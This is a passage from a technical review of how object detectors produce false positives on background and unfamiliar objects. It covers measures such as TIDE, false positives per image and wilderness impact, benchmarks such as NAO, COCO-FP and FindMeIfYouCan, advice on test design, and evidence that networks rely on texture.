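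TIDE's measure of background error can fall along with its measures of other errors when a detector improves. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a modified YOLO detector tested on VisDrone, a collection of photographs taken from drones. The changes reduced the points lost to background errors from 8.1 to 6.4 (21%) and the points lost to missed objects from 12.3 to 10.2 (17%). This comparison covers only one detector and one dataset.

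It is also unclear what the background errors in the three-detector comparison were. Liu and colleagues interpret them as detections on objects outside the labelled classes, like the sharks and coins in the first section. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, takes the same TIDE category to mean that the box contains no real object. TIDE's rule supports neither reading, because it only checks the overlap with labelled boxes. Detections on bare gravel, unlabelled sharks and overlooked sheep can therefore all count as background errors. Even a small box on a labelled sheep can count, because a 40 × 40 patch of wool inside a 200 × 100 box has an IoU of only 0.08.

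Many of the most confident background errors come from missing or faulty labels. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and traced 50 to bad annotations. In some cases the annotators had missed an object, such as a doughnut. Others were matters of judgement, such as whether a mannequin is a person or whether an object's reflection should have the object's label.

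In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) checked COCO's labels on a larger scale by having people annotate the 5,000 validation images again. This raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Part of the increase comes from individually labelling objects that COCO had marked only as groups, and most of the missing objects were small. The new labels added 2,685 objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class was fairly certain, equal to 7.3% of the original 36,781.

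Penquitt and colleagues then compared the new labels with the false positives of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes its list of classes as text. Only 2.1% of all its false positives on COCO pointed to a label error, but the share was 37.9% among those above the confidence threshold that worked best for finding label errors. These figures cover every type of false positive, and the label errors include badly drawn boxes and wrong classes as well as missing objects. Still, the figures are consistent with Bolya and colleagues' finding that bad labels are common among confident mistakes, which lower AP most. A better detector cannot remove this part of the background error and may even find more of the overlooked objects.

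A comparison of datasets also suggests that labelling affects background errors. Bolya and colleagues found that these errors dominated on Pascal VOC, which labels 20 classes, and were less important on COCO. They almost disappeared on Cityscapes, a densely labelled set of street scenes, and on LVIS, which labels more than 1,200 classes in COCO's photographs. The LVIS result is weaker evidence because the scoring rules for LVIS ignore most false positives.

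The comparison by Liu and colleagues shows that background errors still matter to the score even at higher AP, but it doesn't show whether newer detectors draw fewer boxes on bare surfaces.

### Counting false boxes directly

A more direct measure is the number of false positives per image:

false positives per image = false boxes above the threshold / number of images

Pedestrian detection researchers often report false positives per image together with the miss rate, the share of people that the detector fails to find. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) averages the miss rate over nine levels of false positives per image, and the usual levels run from 0.01 to 1. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) identifies 0.1 as a reasonable level for a real system. Some false positives disrupt a system more than others, so *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural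 Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes a narrower count of what it calls ghost detections per image.

Medical researchers use a similar measure for screening. *T-SYNTH* (2025), a set of synthetic breast images, plots the share of lesions found against false positives per image. Most screening exams contain no lesion, and false positives per image directly indicate how much extra work the system creates for clinicians.

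False detections are easiest to count on photographs without any target object, because every box is false and nobody has to decide whether it overlaps an object enough. AP can't be calculated on such photographs alone, because calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. COCO's validation set has almost no photographs of this kind, so developers have to collect their own.

*Deuterium-deuterium fusion charged particle detection using CR-39 and Deep Learning Model* (2025) reports a small test of this type. The detector looks for particle tracks in images of CR-39, a plastic that records them. It mistook impurities for particles in 7 of 20 images of blank plastic. With so few images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57% of blank samples. To confirm a rate of one false box in every thousand images, a developer would need several thousand object-free images,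 preferably from many places.

A count of false positives also needs a count of missed objects beside it, because a detector that never draws a box makes no false detections. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues tested two detectors on COCO with a threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the labelled objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%, mostly because they classified the objects as background. A change that makes a detector more likely to reject rocks may also make it miss more real objects.

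Someone who responds to a camera's alerts will want to know the number of false alarms per hour. At one image per second, 0.1 false positives per image comes to 360 false boxes an hour, but not necessarily 360 alarms. If a detector labels the same boulder as a sheep for ten minutes, it draws 600 false boxes, which a well-designed system could report as a single alarm. The number of alarms therefore depends on how the system combines detections over time as well as on the detector.

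Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, make the same distinction between detections per frame and separate alerts to an operator. They also tested whether a threshold chosen at one location keeps false detections at the target rate elsewhere. They trained YOLO11n, a small YOLO detector, to find people in HERIDAL, a collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. For each version of the detector, they chose a threshold that gave 0.5 false detections per photograph at one location, then applied it unchanged at other locations held out of training. The rate at those other locations was 0.87 in one run (1.7 times the target) and 1.70 in an earlier run with the same training recipe (3.4 times the target).

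The result of the first run also gives precision at the operating threshold, which is the share of the boxes a user sees that are correct. The test photographs, 1,582 in total, included 3,091 people, and the detector found 45.1% of these people, or about 1,394. It also made 0.87 false detections per photograph, or about 1,376 in total, so its precision was 50%. With 0.5 false detections per photograph and the same recall, precision would have been 64%.

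Precision also depends on how often the target appears. HERIDAL has about two people per photograph, far more than a drone would capture while searching an empty mountainside. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier study in which Manzini and Murphy examined a detector that had reached 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on HERIDAL. On 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing woman, the detector produced no useful lead. It labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and failed to detect members of the search team. A detector's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a place with different scenery and few people.

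### Which surfaces cause the errors?

None of these measures shows whether a detector makes more false detections on gravel, grass or walls. A researcher could use COCO-Stuff's pixel labels to look up which surface fills most of each box that TIDE counts as a background error. Nobody appears to have published such a breakdown.

The researcher would have to divide each count by the area that the surface covers. If a detector draws 100 false boxes on grass and 20 on gravel, but the photographs contain ten times as much grass, then gravel causes twice as many errors per unit of area. The researcher would also have to set a score threshold, because a surface that attracts many low-scoring boxes may cause no false detections at the threshold people use. Someone would still have to look at the boxes, because an area that the annotators marked as grass may contain a small object that the detector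 wasn't trained to recognize, such as a snail.

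## How are tests for these errors built, and what do they show?

COCO's validation photographs come from the same source as its training photographs, so they give a detector few chances to mistake something unfamiliar for an object. Researchers have therefore built test sets with many more. Most of the photographs in these sets show objects the detector wasn't trained to recognize, so the results are only indirect evidence of how often it mistakes bare rock or grass for an object. The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs.

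### Adding unknown objects to an ordinary test

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the first protocol for what they call open-set detection, in which some test photographs show objects of classes missing from the detector's training labels. The detectors learn the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, which do not include elephants, clocks or scissors. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues, 2022) reuses and describes one version of this protocol, with nearly 10,000 test photographs. About half come from VOC, and the other 4,952 are COCO photographs that contain no objects of VOC classes, so a perfect detector would draw no boxes on them.

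The measure that goes with this protocol, called wilderness impact, compares the detector's precision on the ordinary photographs with its precision on the whole set:

wilderness impact = (precision on ordinary photographs / precision on all photographs) − 1

Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on the ordinary photographs and 800 of them are correct, so its precision is 0.8. On the added photographs it draws another 100 boxes, all false. Precision drops to 800/1,100 = 0.727, and the wilderness impact is 0.8/0.727 − 1 = 0.1. The correct boxes cancel out of the formula, which leaves

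wilderness impact = false boxes on added photographs / all boxes on ordinary photographs

or 100/1,000 in this example. Because the number of boxes depends on the confidence threshold, *Objects in Semantic Topology* (2021) calculates both precisions at the point where recall is 0.8.

The shorter formula shows how wilderness impact can mislead. Using twice as many added photographs of the same kind doubles it, although the detector is no worse. Mistakes on ordinary photographs lower it. For example, a second detector might need 2,000 boxes to find the same 800 objects, and draw 150 false boxes on the added photographs. Its wilderness impact would be 150/2,000 = 0.075, which looks better than the first detector's 0.1, although it makes 50% more mistakes on unknown objects. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) therefore warns that the measure is only meaningful when the detectors have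 similar precision.

Researchers often also report the absolute open-set error, which is the number of unknown objects to which the detector gives a known label. This count can be high even when the wilderness impact is low. One version of a detector in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* had a wilderness impact of 0.0183, a drop in precision of less than 2%, but it gave known labels to 1,700 unknown objects.

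The count covers only labelled objects, so it leaves out boxes on grass or walls. Wilderness impact can include these boxes if it is calculated from every box on the added photographs, but it doesn't separate them from boxes on elephants. Missing labels also distort these measurements, so *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) adds a test on GraspNet-1Billion, a fully labelled dataset.

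Dhamija and colleagues found that the leading detectors of the time often mistook unknown objects for known ones with high confidence. In their opening examples, which show elephants and other objects the detectors weren't trained to recognize, Faster R-CNN detected a cow (score 0.96) and a horse (0.93), and RetinaNet detected a cow (0.77). They also found that detectors with different designs responded differently. RetinaNet scores each class separately, with no limit on how much an object can differ from a real cow and still get a high cow score. YOLOv2 also computes an "objectness" score, meant as the probability that a region contains a known object. They found that this score was high for many unknown objects too, so they regard it as a sign of objects in general.

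A background class like the one in Faster R-CNN gives only limited protection against these errors. Dhamija and colleagues report that even on objects of known classes, the background score is higher than the score for the correct class. Detectors with a background class therefore compare each object class's score with the threshold separately, regardless of the background score. If a patch scores 0.35 for sheep and 0.6 for background, the detector will still report a sheep at a threshold of 0.3.

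The "unknown" objects in such a test may not be new to the detector. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that they may have appeared in its training images as unlabelled background. If VOC's training photographs include unlabelled laptops, a test with laptops partly measures whether the detector learned to treat them as background, rather than how it responds to an object that never appeared in training. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to search the training photographs for unlabelled examples of each test class.

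### Collecting a detector's own mistakes

Lau and colleagues built Natural Adversarial Objects (NAO) from EfficientDet-D7's confident mistakes on Open Images. A predicted box counted as a mistake if it matched no labelled object or matched an object of another class. Five annotators judged each photograph, and the 7,934 that passed by majority vote contain 9,943 objects of COCO's 80 classes.

The Open Images training set has about 1.9 million photographs. If Lau and colleagues ran the detector on all of them, they confirmed a confident mistake in about one in 240. The true rate must be higher, because the annotators also rejected photographs in which the object was blurred or partly hidden, but the figure is a rough guide to how unusual NAO's photographs are.

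Lau and colleagues tested seven detectors on the collection. They then rescored the detectors, no longer counting a box as false if it matched an object outside COCO's classes, such as a shark.

| Detector | mAP on COCO | mAP on NAO | Fall | mAP on NAO, untaught objects excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36% | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 70% | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 60% | 24.6 |
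| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 72% | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 71% | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 70% | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 75% | 26.6 |

(YOLOv3's COCO score comes from a different set of COCO test photographs.)

EfficientDet-D7 has the largest fall, but the choice of photographs put it at a disadvantage. Suppose detectors A and B each make a confident mistake on 1,000 of 100,000 photographs, with 400 of those photographs in common. If a researcher collects A's 1,000 mistakes as a test set, A fails on every photograph and B on 40%. Collecting B's mistakes instead reverses the result, though both detectors have the same 1% error rate across all 100,000 photographs.

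The EfficientDet scores fit this explanation. D2, D4 and D7 are increasingly large versions of one design, and each larger version scores higher on COCO. On NAO, D4 scores higher than D2, but D7 scores lower than D4. Lau and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are no more robust than older ones, but D7's low score is poor evidence for that.

Choosing photographs that D7 got wrong probably doesn't account for most of the fall, though. RetinaNet wasn't used to choose them, and it lost almost as large a share of its mAP as D7 did. But all seven detectors were trained on COCO and are likely to share some mistakes, so the selection also lowers the other detectors' scores by an unknown amount.

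Faster R-CNN's small fall is also doubtful. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, and the two networks in the table are about the same size, with 44 million and 42 million weights respectively. Their NAO scores are close, at 15.2 and 13.5, but their COCO scores differ by 16.7 points. When objects it wasn't trained to detect are excluded, Faster R-CNN even scores higher on a set of difficult photographs than on COCO. Its COCO score of 21.2 may come from a weaker version of the detector than the one Lau and colleagues ran on NAO. If the correct score were near Mask R-CNN's 37.9, the fall would be about 64%, similar to the others.

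NAO's low scores reflect false boxes more than missed objects. D7's average recall on NAO was 40.8 out of 100, so its mAP would have been about 40.8 if all its correct boxes had ranked above all its false ones. Its mAP was 13.6, about 27 points lower. Excluding boxes on objects it wasn't trained to detect recovers 13 of those points. The other 14 were lost to the remaining false boxes, such as those that label a car as a motorcycle. Some of these may still be on objects outside the training classes, because the annotators drew a complete set of boxes only for COCO's classes.

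The scores on COCO and NAO also differ because COCO's validation photographs contain an average of 7.4 labelled objects and NAO's contain 1.25. When there are fewer objects to find, the same number of false boxes lowers AP more. If a detector finds all 10 airplanes in a test set but also labels 30 sharks as airplanes with higher confidence, its AP for airplanes is 10/40 = 0.25. If the test set had 100 more airplanes and the detector found them all, also with lower confidence than the sharks, AP would rise to 110/140 = 0.79, even though the detector made the same 30 mistakes. A 75% fall in mAP therefore does not mean that the detector is wrong four times as often.

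Lau and colleagues also shuffled patches of the objects and replaced the backgrounds to examine how texture and scene affected the detectors' responses.

### Photographs with nothing to find

COCO-FP, by Liu and colleagues, isolates false positives more cleanly. It adds photographs with no object from COCO's 80 classes to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, so every box a detector draws on the added photographs is wrong. Liu and colleagues calculated AP for the enlarged set. The labelled objects and the detector's boxes on the original photographs stay the same, so any drop in AP must come from false boxes on the added ones.

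The photographs come from ImageNet-1K, a large collection sorted by category, in which most pictures show one main object. Liu and colleagues first removed categories that overlap with COCO's classes, such as ducks, because COCO has a class for birds, and compasses, which some people might accept as clocks. They then ran Co-DETR, the most accurate detector in their comparison, on 50 photographs from each of the about 600 remaining categories and dropped the categories in which it drew few or no boxes.

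Liu and colleagues kept photographs from the remaining categories on which Co-DETR had drawn a box with a score above 0.3. People checked these photographs and removed any that showed a COCO object or more than one object. Each category contributed at most 100 photographs, those with the highest scores. Co-DETR had mistaken koalas, sea lions and dugongs for bears, but Liu and colleagues kept only the dugongs, which had caused the most errors. The final set has 3,772 photographs in 50 categories.

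The following results are for AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Detector | COCO | COCO-FP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.7 | 2.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| RetinaNet | 60.9 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| DETR | 63.8 | 59.5 | 4.3 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv10-X | 71.3 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

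Accuracy on COCO predicts these losses poorly. RT-DETR, a fast detector based on DETR, and YOLOv9-E score much higher on COCO than Faster R-CNN but lose more than twice as many points. DINO, another descendant of DETR, has a high COCO score and a small loss. DETR-type detectors have both the smallest and the largest loss in the table, so the type explains little, though Liu and colleagues suggest that these detectors do worse on COCO-FP than others.

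The table allows a fairer comparison of designs between Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, because the versions that Liu and colleagues tested have the same backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the photograph), image size and length of training. Faster R-CNN, which has a background class, lost 3.1 points, while RetinaNet, which scores each class separately, lost 4.0. Yet on ordinary COCO photographs, Bolya and colleagues found that RetinaNet had one of the lowest background errors. A difference of 0.9 points between two trained networks is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a low background error on familiar scenes may not carry over to unfamiliar objects.

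Liu and colleagues tested six detector families in more than one size, and in each family the largest version lost more points than the smallest. The smallest YOLOv5 lost 3.3 points and the largest lost 4.7. This is partly because a detector with a higher AP has more points to lose. As a share of the original score, the small version of YOLOv9 lost 10.7% and the large one lost 9.8%.

Most of the drop in YOLOv9-E's mAP came from confident mistakes. Its mAP (here averaged over stricter IoU thresholds as well) was 55.6 on COCO alone and 50.2 with the extra photographs added. When Liu and colleagues discarded all the boxes on the extra photographs that scored above 0.3, mAP rose to 54.5, so those boxes accounted for 4.3 of the 5.4 points lost. A user with a threshold of 0.3 would see all of them.

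COCO-FP has the same selection problem as NAO, except that its photographs were selected using Co-DETR instead of EfficientDet-D7. Co-DETR's loss of 5.0 points is therefore probably too high compared with the other detectors' losses, and it might have matched DINO on photographs chosen another way. The method also leaves out anything that would fool the other detectors but not Co-DETR.

Many developers start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, as Fontanel and colleagues did for their Faster R-CNN. A detector built this way may already have been trained on some of COCO-FP's photographs, labeled with the correct category, while a detector trained only on COCO has not. Differences between detectors in the table may partly result from this earlier training.

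The points lost also depend on which classes the detector confuses. COCO's validation set has 11,004 labelled people, so a hundred false detections of people would hardly change AP for that class. A hundred dugongs detected as bears could lower AP for bears much more, because the photographs contain far fewer bears. For someone who uses a detector only to find people, its false boxes for that class are more useful to examine than the average across classes.

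The newest detectors in Liu and colleagues' comparison date from 2024, so it does not cover YOLO26.

### Does it help to name the distractions?

Some detectors take their list of classes as text. If such a detector often labels dugongs as bears, the user might fix this by adding "dugong" to the list and discarding the boxes with that label. Liu and colleagues tried this with the names of all 50 extra categories. They tested Grounding DINO and the faster YOLO-World, each with and without training on COCO.

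| Detector | Extra names | COCO | COCO-FP | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-X, no COCO training | no | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 |
| YOLO-World-X, no COCO training | yes | 62.7 | 58.1 | 4.6 |
| Grounding DINO-T, no COCO training | no | 64.4 | 60.3 | 4.1 |
| Grounding DINO-T, no COCO training | yes | 61.4 | 60.2 | 1.2 |
| YOLO-World-X, COCO training | no | 71.6 | 65.2 | 6.4 |
| YOLO-World-X, COCO training | yes | 71.6 | 65.0 | 6.6 |
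| Grounding DINO-B, COCO training | no | 74.2 | 71.0 | 3.2 |
| Grounding DINO-B, COCO training | yes | 69.5 | 66.9 | 2.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing the troublesome categories in advance is not particularly helpful. The final scores support this, but with the extra names, the added photographs lowered Grounding DINO-T's score by only 1.2 points instead of 4.1. Its final score did not improve because the longer list of names also lowered its score on ordinary COCO photographs by 3 points. Liu and colleagues note that Grounding DINO can give anomalous results with the extra names, so the drop on COCO may be a software fault rather than an unavoidable effect of the longer list.

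Training on COCO improved YOLO-World's overall scores but increased its loss from 5.2 points to 6.4. The loss for GLIP-L, a third detector that takes text, rose from 5.0 to 7.8. Part of the increase may again come from the higher starting score.

### Photographs on which the detector finds nothing

COCO-FP began with photographs on which a detector had made a mistake. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined an older benchmark that left out photographs without a detection only when calculating the scores. Researchers use this benchmark to compare add-on programs that try to flag a detector's doubtful boxes. They train a detector on Pascal VOC or on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and run it on photographs from COCO and Open Images that are supposed to contain none of the classes it learned. Every box on these photographs counts as an error that the add-on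 program should flag.

The usual scores measure how well the program separates boxes on "unknown" photographs from boxes on ordinary ones. To compute one of these scores, FPR95, researchers set the program to accept 95% of the boxes on ordinary photographs, then measure the share of boxes on "unknown" photographs that it also accepts.

Montoya and colleagues found known classes in photographs that should have had none. Some showed people, or parts of people, with or without labels. Others showed dining tables, a VOC class, and were included because the annotators had labelled the spoons, glasses and food but not the table. The test counts a correct detection of a person in such a photograph as a false positive, and credits the add-on program for flagging it.

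The benchmark's scores also leave out every photograph on which the detector draws no box above its threshold. This was a large share of the photographs for Faster R-CNN:

| Training set | Open Images photographs without a box | COCO photographs without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 27% | 36% |
| BDD100k | 59% | 45% |

If the concern is false detections, the detector got these photographs right. After training on driving scenes, Faster R-CNN drew a box on only 41% of the Open Images photographs, and the share with a false box must be somewhat lower, since some of the boxes surrounded real people. The older scores do not reflect this success. Suppose one detector draws a false box on 10 of 100 photographs and another on 90, and the add-on program flags 80% of each detector's false boxes. The program gets the same score for both, but it misses two false boxes from the first detector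 and 18 from the second.

Montoya and colleagues look at the same photographs but regard ignored objects as a possible danger, because a self-driving car must detect that something is in the way even if it cannot identify it. Fontanel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on city streets that meets a wild animal on a country road. If the detector treats the animal as background, it makes no false detection, but the car may hit the animal. This detector would still score well on a test that measured only false detections.

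The new benchmark contains 7,767 photographs. To build it, Montoya and colleagues automatically removed photographs with labelled objects of the known classes, then inspected the rest by hand for unlabelled ones. They sorted the photographs for the VOC detectors into "near" and "far" groups. The near group shows objects that resemble a VOC class, such as foxes and leopards (VOC has dogs and cats) or beds (VOC has sofas). The photographs for the BDD100k detectors form a third group, "farther". For each group, Montoya and colleagues report the share of labelled unknown objects that a detector assigns to a known class. Unlike the absolute open-set error, this share can be compared between test sets of different sizes.

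The tests combined Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR with a range of add-on programs for flagging unknown objects. The detectors gave known labels to unknown objects most often in the near group and least often in the farther group. This agrees with the mistakes in NAO, such as the shark labelled as an airplane. The programs correctly flagged about 14% of unknown objects in the near group and between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of program, in the farther group. The detectors drew no box around most unknown objects.

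The comparison with the farther group is less reliable than the one between near and far, because both the detectors and the photographs differ. A detector trained on street scenes may produce no detection for a camel because camels are unlike cars, or because its training taught it to recognize a narrower range of things as objects.

In the farther group, a much larger share of the boxes flagged as unknown matched no labelled object. Some of these boxes may lie on bare surfaces, but others may contain objects that were never labelled. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge these unlabelled objects as the main limitation of their measures.

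### Designing a test for bare surfaces

A test of how often a sheep detector reports sheep on empty hillsides could avoid most of these problems. The developer should choose the photographs before running any detector on them, so that no detector has an advantage. If mistakes are so rare that this would take too many photographs, the developer can search for them with several different detectors, but should also report how many photographs were searched, which helps readers judge how rare the mistakes are. NAO's 7,934 photographs, for example, came from a collection of 1.9 million.

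Reviewers then need to check every photograph for sheep, including distant and partly hidden ones, because filtering by labels alone missed people and tables in the benchmark that Montoya and colleagues corrected. Reviewers should also mark any other objects, so that a box on a goat can be counted separately from a box on a boulder. Neither NAO nor COCO-FP provides these separate counts.

An estimate of how often a detector makes these errors has to include photographs in which it draws no box, because those are its successes. Choosing only scenes that cause errors also leaves out successes, and choosing only easy scenes biases the estimate just as badly in the other direction. Lau and colleagues used six kinds of scene, including a beach, a forest and a mountain, for their experiments with replaced backgrounds, but picked scenes in which Mask R-CNN found nothing with a score above 0.1. That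 was sensible for their purpose, but it means the scenes can't be used to estimate how often a detector reports objects on a beach.

The developer should set the threshold on a separate set of ordinary photographs, keep it fixed, and report both the number of false boxes per empty photograph and the share of real sheep found. Unlike a fall in AP, the number of false boxes per empty photograph does not depend on how many sheep the test set contains.

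To compare two designs, the developer would need to train both on the same photographs with the same backbone and image size, preferably several times each. Otherwise, a difference as small as the 0.9 points between Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet could be due to chance.

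## Do detectors go by texture rather than shape?

A detector that recognised sheep mainly by their fleece could easily mistake a boulder covered in pale lichen for a sheep. Good evidence shows that neural networks can rely heavily on texture, but most of it comes from image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. An older finding suggests that detectors rely on edges instead.

### A car in the water

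The deformable parts model, a leading object detector before neural networks, confidently detected a car on open water in one photograph. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) used this photograph to introduce a method, later known as HOGgles, for showing what a detector's features retain of an image.

A detector computes numbers called features from the pixels and bases its scores on them. This detector used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). A program computes these by dividing the image into small cells and recording how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each direction. The result is mainly a record of edges. It leaves out colour, evens out differences in lighting and is unaffected by small shifts in an edge's position.

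Many images have the same HOG features, so no formula can recover the original from them. Vondrick and colleagues instead had a program learn from about a million image patches. It built two matching dictionaries of about 1,000 entries each: U contains small pieces of image, and V contains the HOG features of those pieces. To draw a set of features φ, the program looks for a small number of entries in V that add up to φ when multiplied by suitable weights α. It then combines the matching pieces of image with the same weights:

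φ ≈ Vα

drawing = Uα

The drawing of the patch of water looks like a car. Other confident false detections, including people detected on cherries and chairs detected on buses, also looked like the reported objects when drawn this way. Vondrick and colleagues attributed these errors to the features and concluded that neither a better learning algorithm nor more training data was likely to remove them.

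The drawings alone are weak evidence, because the program builds them from pieces of real photographs and people readily see familiar objects in blurred pictures. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) reports a more demanding test. For each of several classes, the researchers took about 5,000 of the detector's highest-scoring boxes, around 20% of which were correct, and had 25 people judge each box from its HOG drawing. People ranked the car boxes about as well as the detector did and the chair boxes only slightly better. When they saw the original photographs of the chair boxes, they were almost perfect. Much of the information that separates real chairs from false ones was therefore missing from the drawings, though some of it may still be in the features, which contain finer detail than the drawings show.

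HOG mainly records edges, so reliance on texture can't be the only cause of false detections on background. Edges on the water apparently fell roughly where a car has them. But HOG also retains some texture. When Vondrick and colleagues had the program draw in colour, it often coloured grass and sky correctly, so these materials seem to leave recognisable patterns in the features.

The pessimism about training data applies to detectors with fixed features, such as HOG, a formula chosen in advance. Training cannot restore the information HOG discards. A neural network learns its features, so training can teach it to keep the information that distinguishes cars from water, as long as the training photographs include this kind of water.

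### The cat in elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They took photographs of objects from 16 categories and used style transfer to redraw each object with the texture from another picture, such as a close-up of elephant skin or of many bottles side by side. They produced 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture belonged to different categories.

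One of their pictures shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gave the ordinary photograph of the cat a score of 71.1% for tabby cat. It gave the elephant-skinned cat 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a lemur) and 9.6% for black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

Ten people and four networks classified the full set. The people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

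| | Answers that matched the shape | Answers that matched the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares exclude answers that matched neither cue, and many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise. They also aren't accuracy scores, although The Register's *Object-recognition AI* reported them that way. A picture of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and Geirhos and colleagues told participants there was no right or wrong answer.

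The networks may favour texture because it is enough for the task they were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and not their arrangement. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos gave The Register the example of a tyre pattern that appears only in pictures of cars. Such a pattern may be easier for a network to learn than the shape of a car, which is larger and changes with the viewpoint.

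The preference also depends on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the texture of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the altered pictures. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the same network design trained on the original pictures.

In the experiment with conflicting shape and texture cues, Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four networks had already classified correctly. This makes the comparison between shape and texture fair, but it doesn't show how many of the world's textures would make a network report an object.

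### Which textures lead to which classes?

Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, looked for such links without choosing likely textures in advance. They ran ResNet-50 on 5,640 photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset, which sorts pictures under 47 words such as "striped", "cracked" and "scaly". For each pair of a texture and an ImageNet class, they calculated

effect = pictures of the texture that the network assigned to the class / all pictures of the texture

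These are the most common answers for some of the textures:

| Texture | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb 73.1% | chain mail 7.1% | velvet 2.7% |
| Striped | zebra 38.1% | tiger 16.9% | velvet 9.3% |
| Stratified | cliff 30.5% | velvet 14.0% | stone wall 12.5% |
| Dotted | bib 24.8% | shower curtain 14.8% | wallet 9.7% |
| Cracked | stone wall 15.8% | guillotine 7.4% | spider web 7.4% |
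| Scaly | honeycomb 13.5% | tile roof 7.1% | wool 6.1% |
| Matted | wool 13.2% | komondor 7.0% | wig 5.9% |

(A komondor is a dog with a corded white coat.)

Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for a link between dots and bibs, but Hoak and McDaniel easily found several bibs with polka dots in ImageNet's training pictures. None of the three most common labels for scaly textures was a fish or a reptile, even though that link would be easier to guess. Most of the links are weak. For 34 of the 47 textures, even the most common label accounts for less than 20% of the pictures.

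Some of these answers may be correct. The honeycombed pictures include real honeycombs as well as bathroom tiles, and a picture of layered rock may well show a cliff. The network also had to choose one of 1,000 classes for every picture, even when none fit well. Velvet is among the three most common answers for 19 of the 47 textures, which suggests the network uses it as a catch-all for surfaces. COCO has no class for velvet, cliffs or stone walls, so a detector trained on COCO should reject all of these surfaces as background.

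Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, refined the measure and used a much larger collection of 362,880 synthetic pictures in 56 texture categories. Their Texture Association Value for a texture and a class is

TAV = PT × (1 − TH) × PO × (1 − OH)

PT is the effect from the earlier work. PO is the share of the texture pictures assigned to the class that show this texture. TH and OH are entropies. TH measures how widely the network spreads the texture's pictures over the classes, and OH measures how widely the class's pictures are spread over the textures. Suppose the network labels half of all striped pictures as zebras, and 80% of the pictures it labels as zebras are striped. If the entropies, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.4 and 0.3, the value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.17. A class gets a low value if the network assigns pictures of many different textures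 to it, as it does with velvet.

More than 25,000 of the synthetic pictures, about 7% of the collection, received an object label with over 96% confidence. That is a lot for pictures supposed to show only texture.

Hoak and colleagues also report that classifiers were far more accurate on ordinary photographs that contained the usual texture for their class, with a difference of up to 66%. They also found that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, a set that classifiers get wrong with high confidence, had a texture that didn't fit the true class.

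These results are partly circular, because Hoak and colleagues inferred the texture in each photograph from the classifier's own scores. They compared those scores with the typical scores for each texture and chose the closest match. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a zebra, its scores resemble those for striped pictures, so the method will probably report stripes. The method will probably report some other texture if the classifier labels the same zebra as a sofa. Correct answers would then tend to coincide with the expected texture even if the classifier did not use texture at all.

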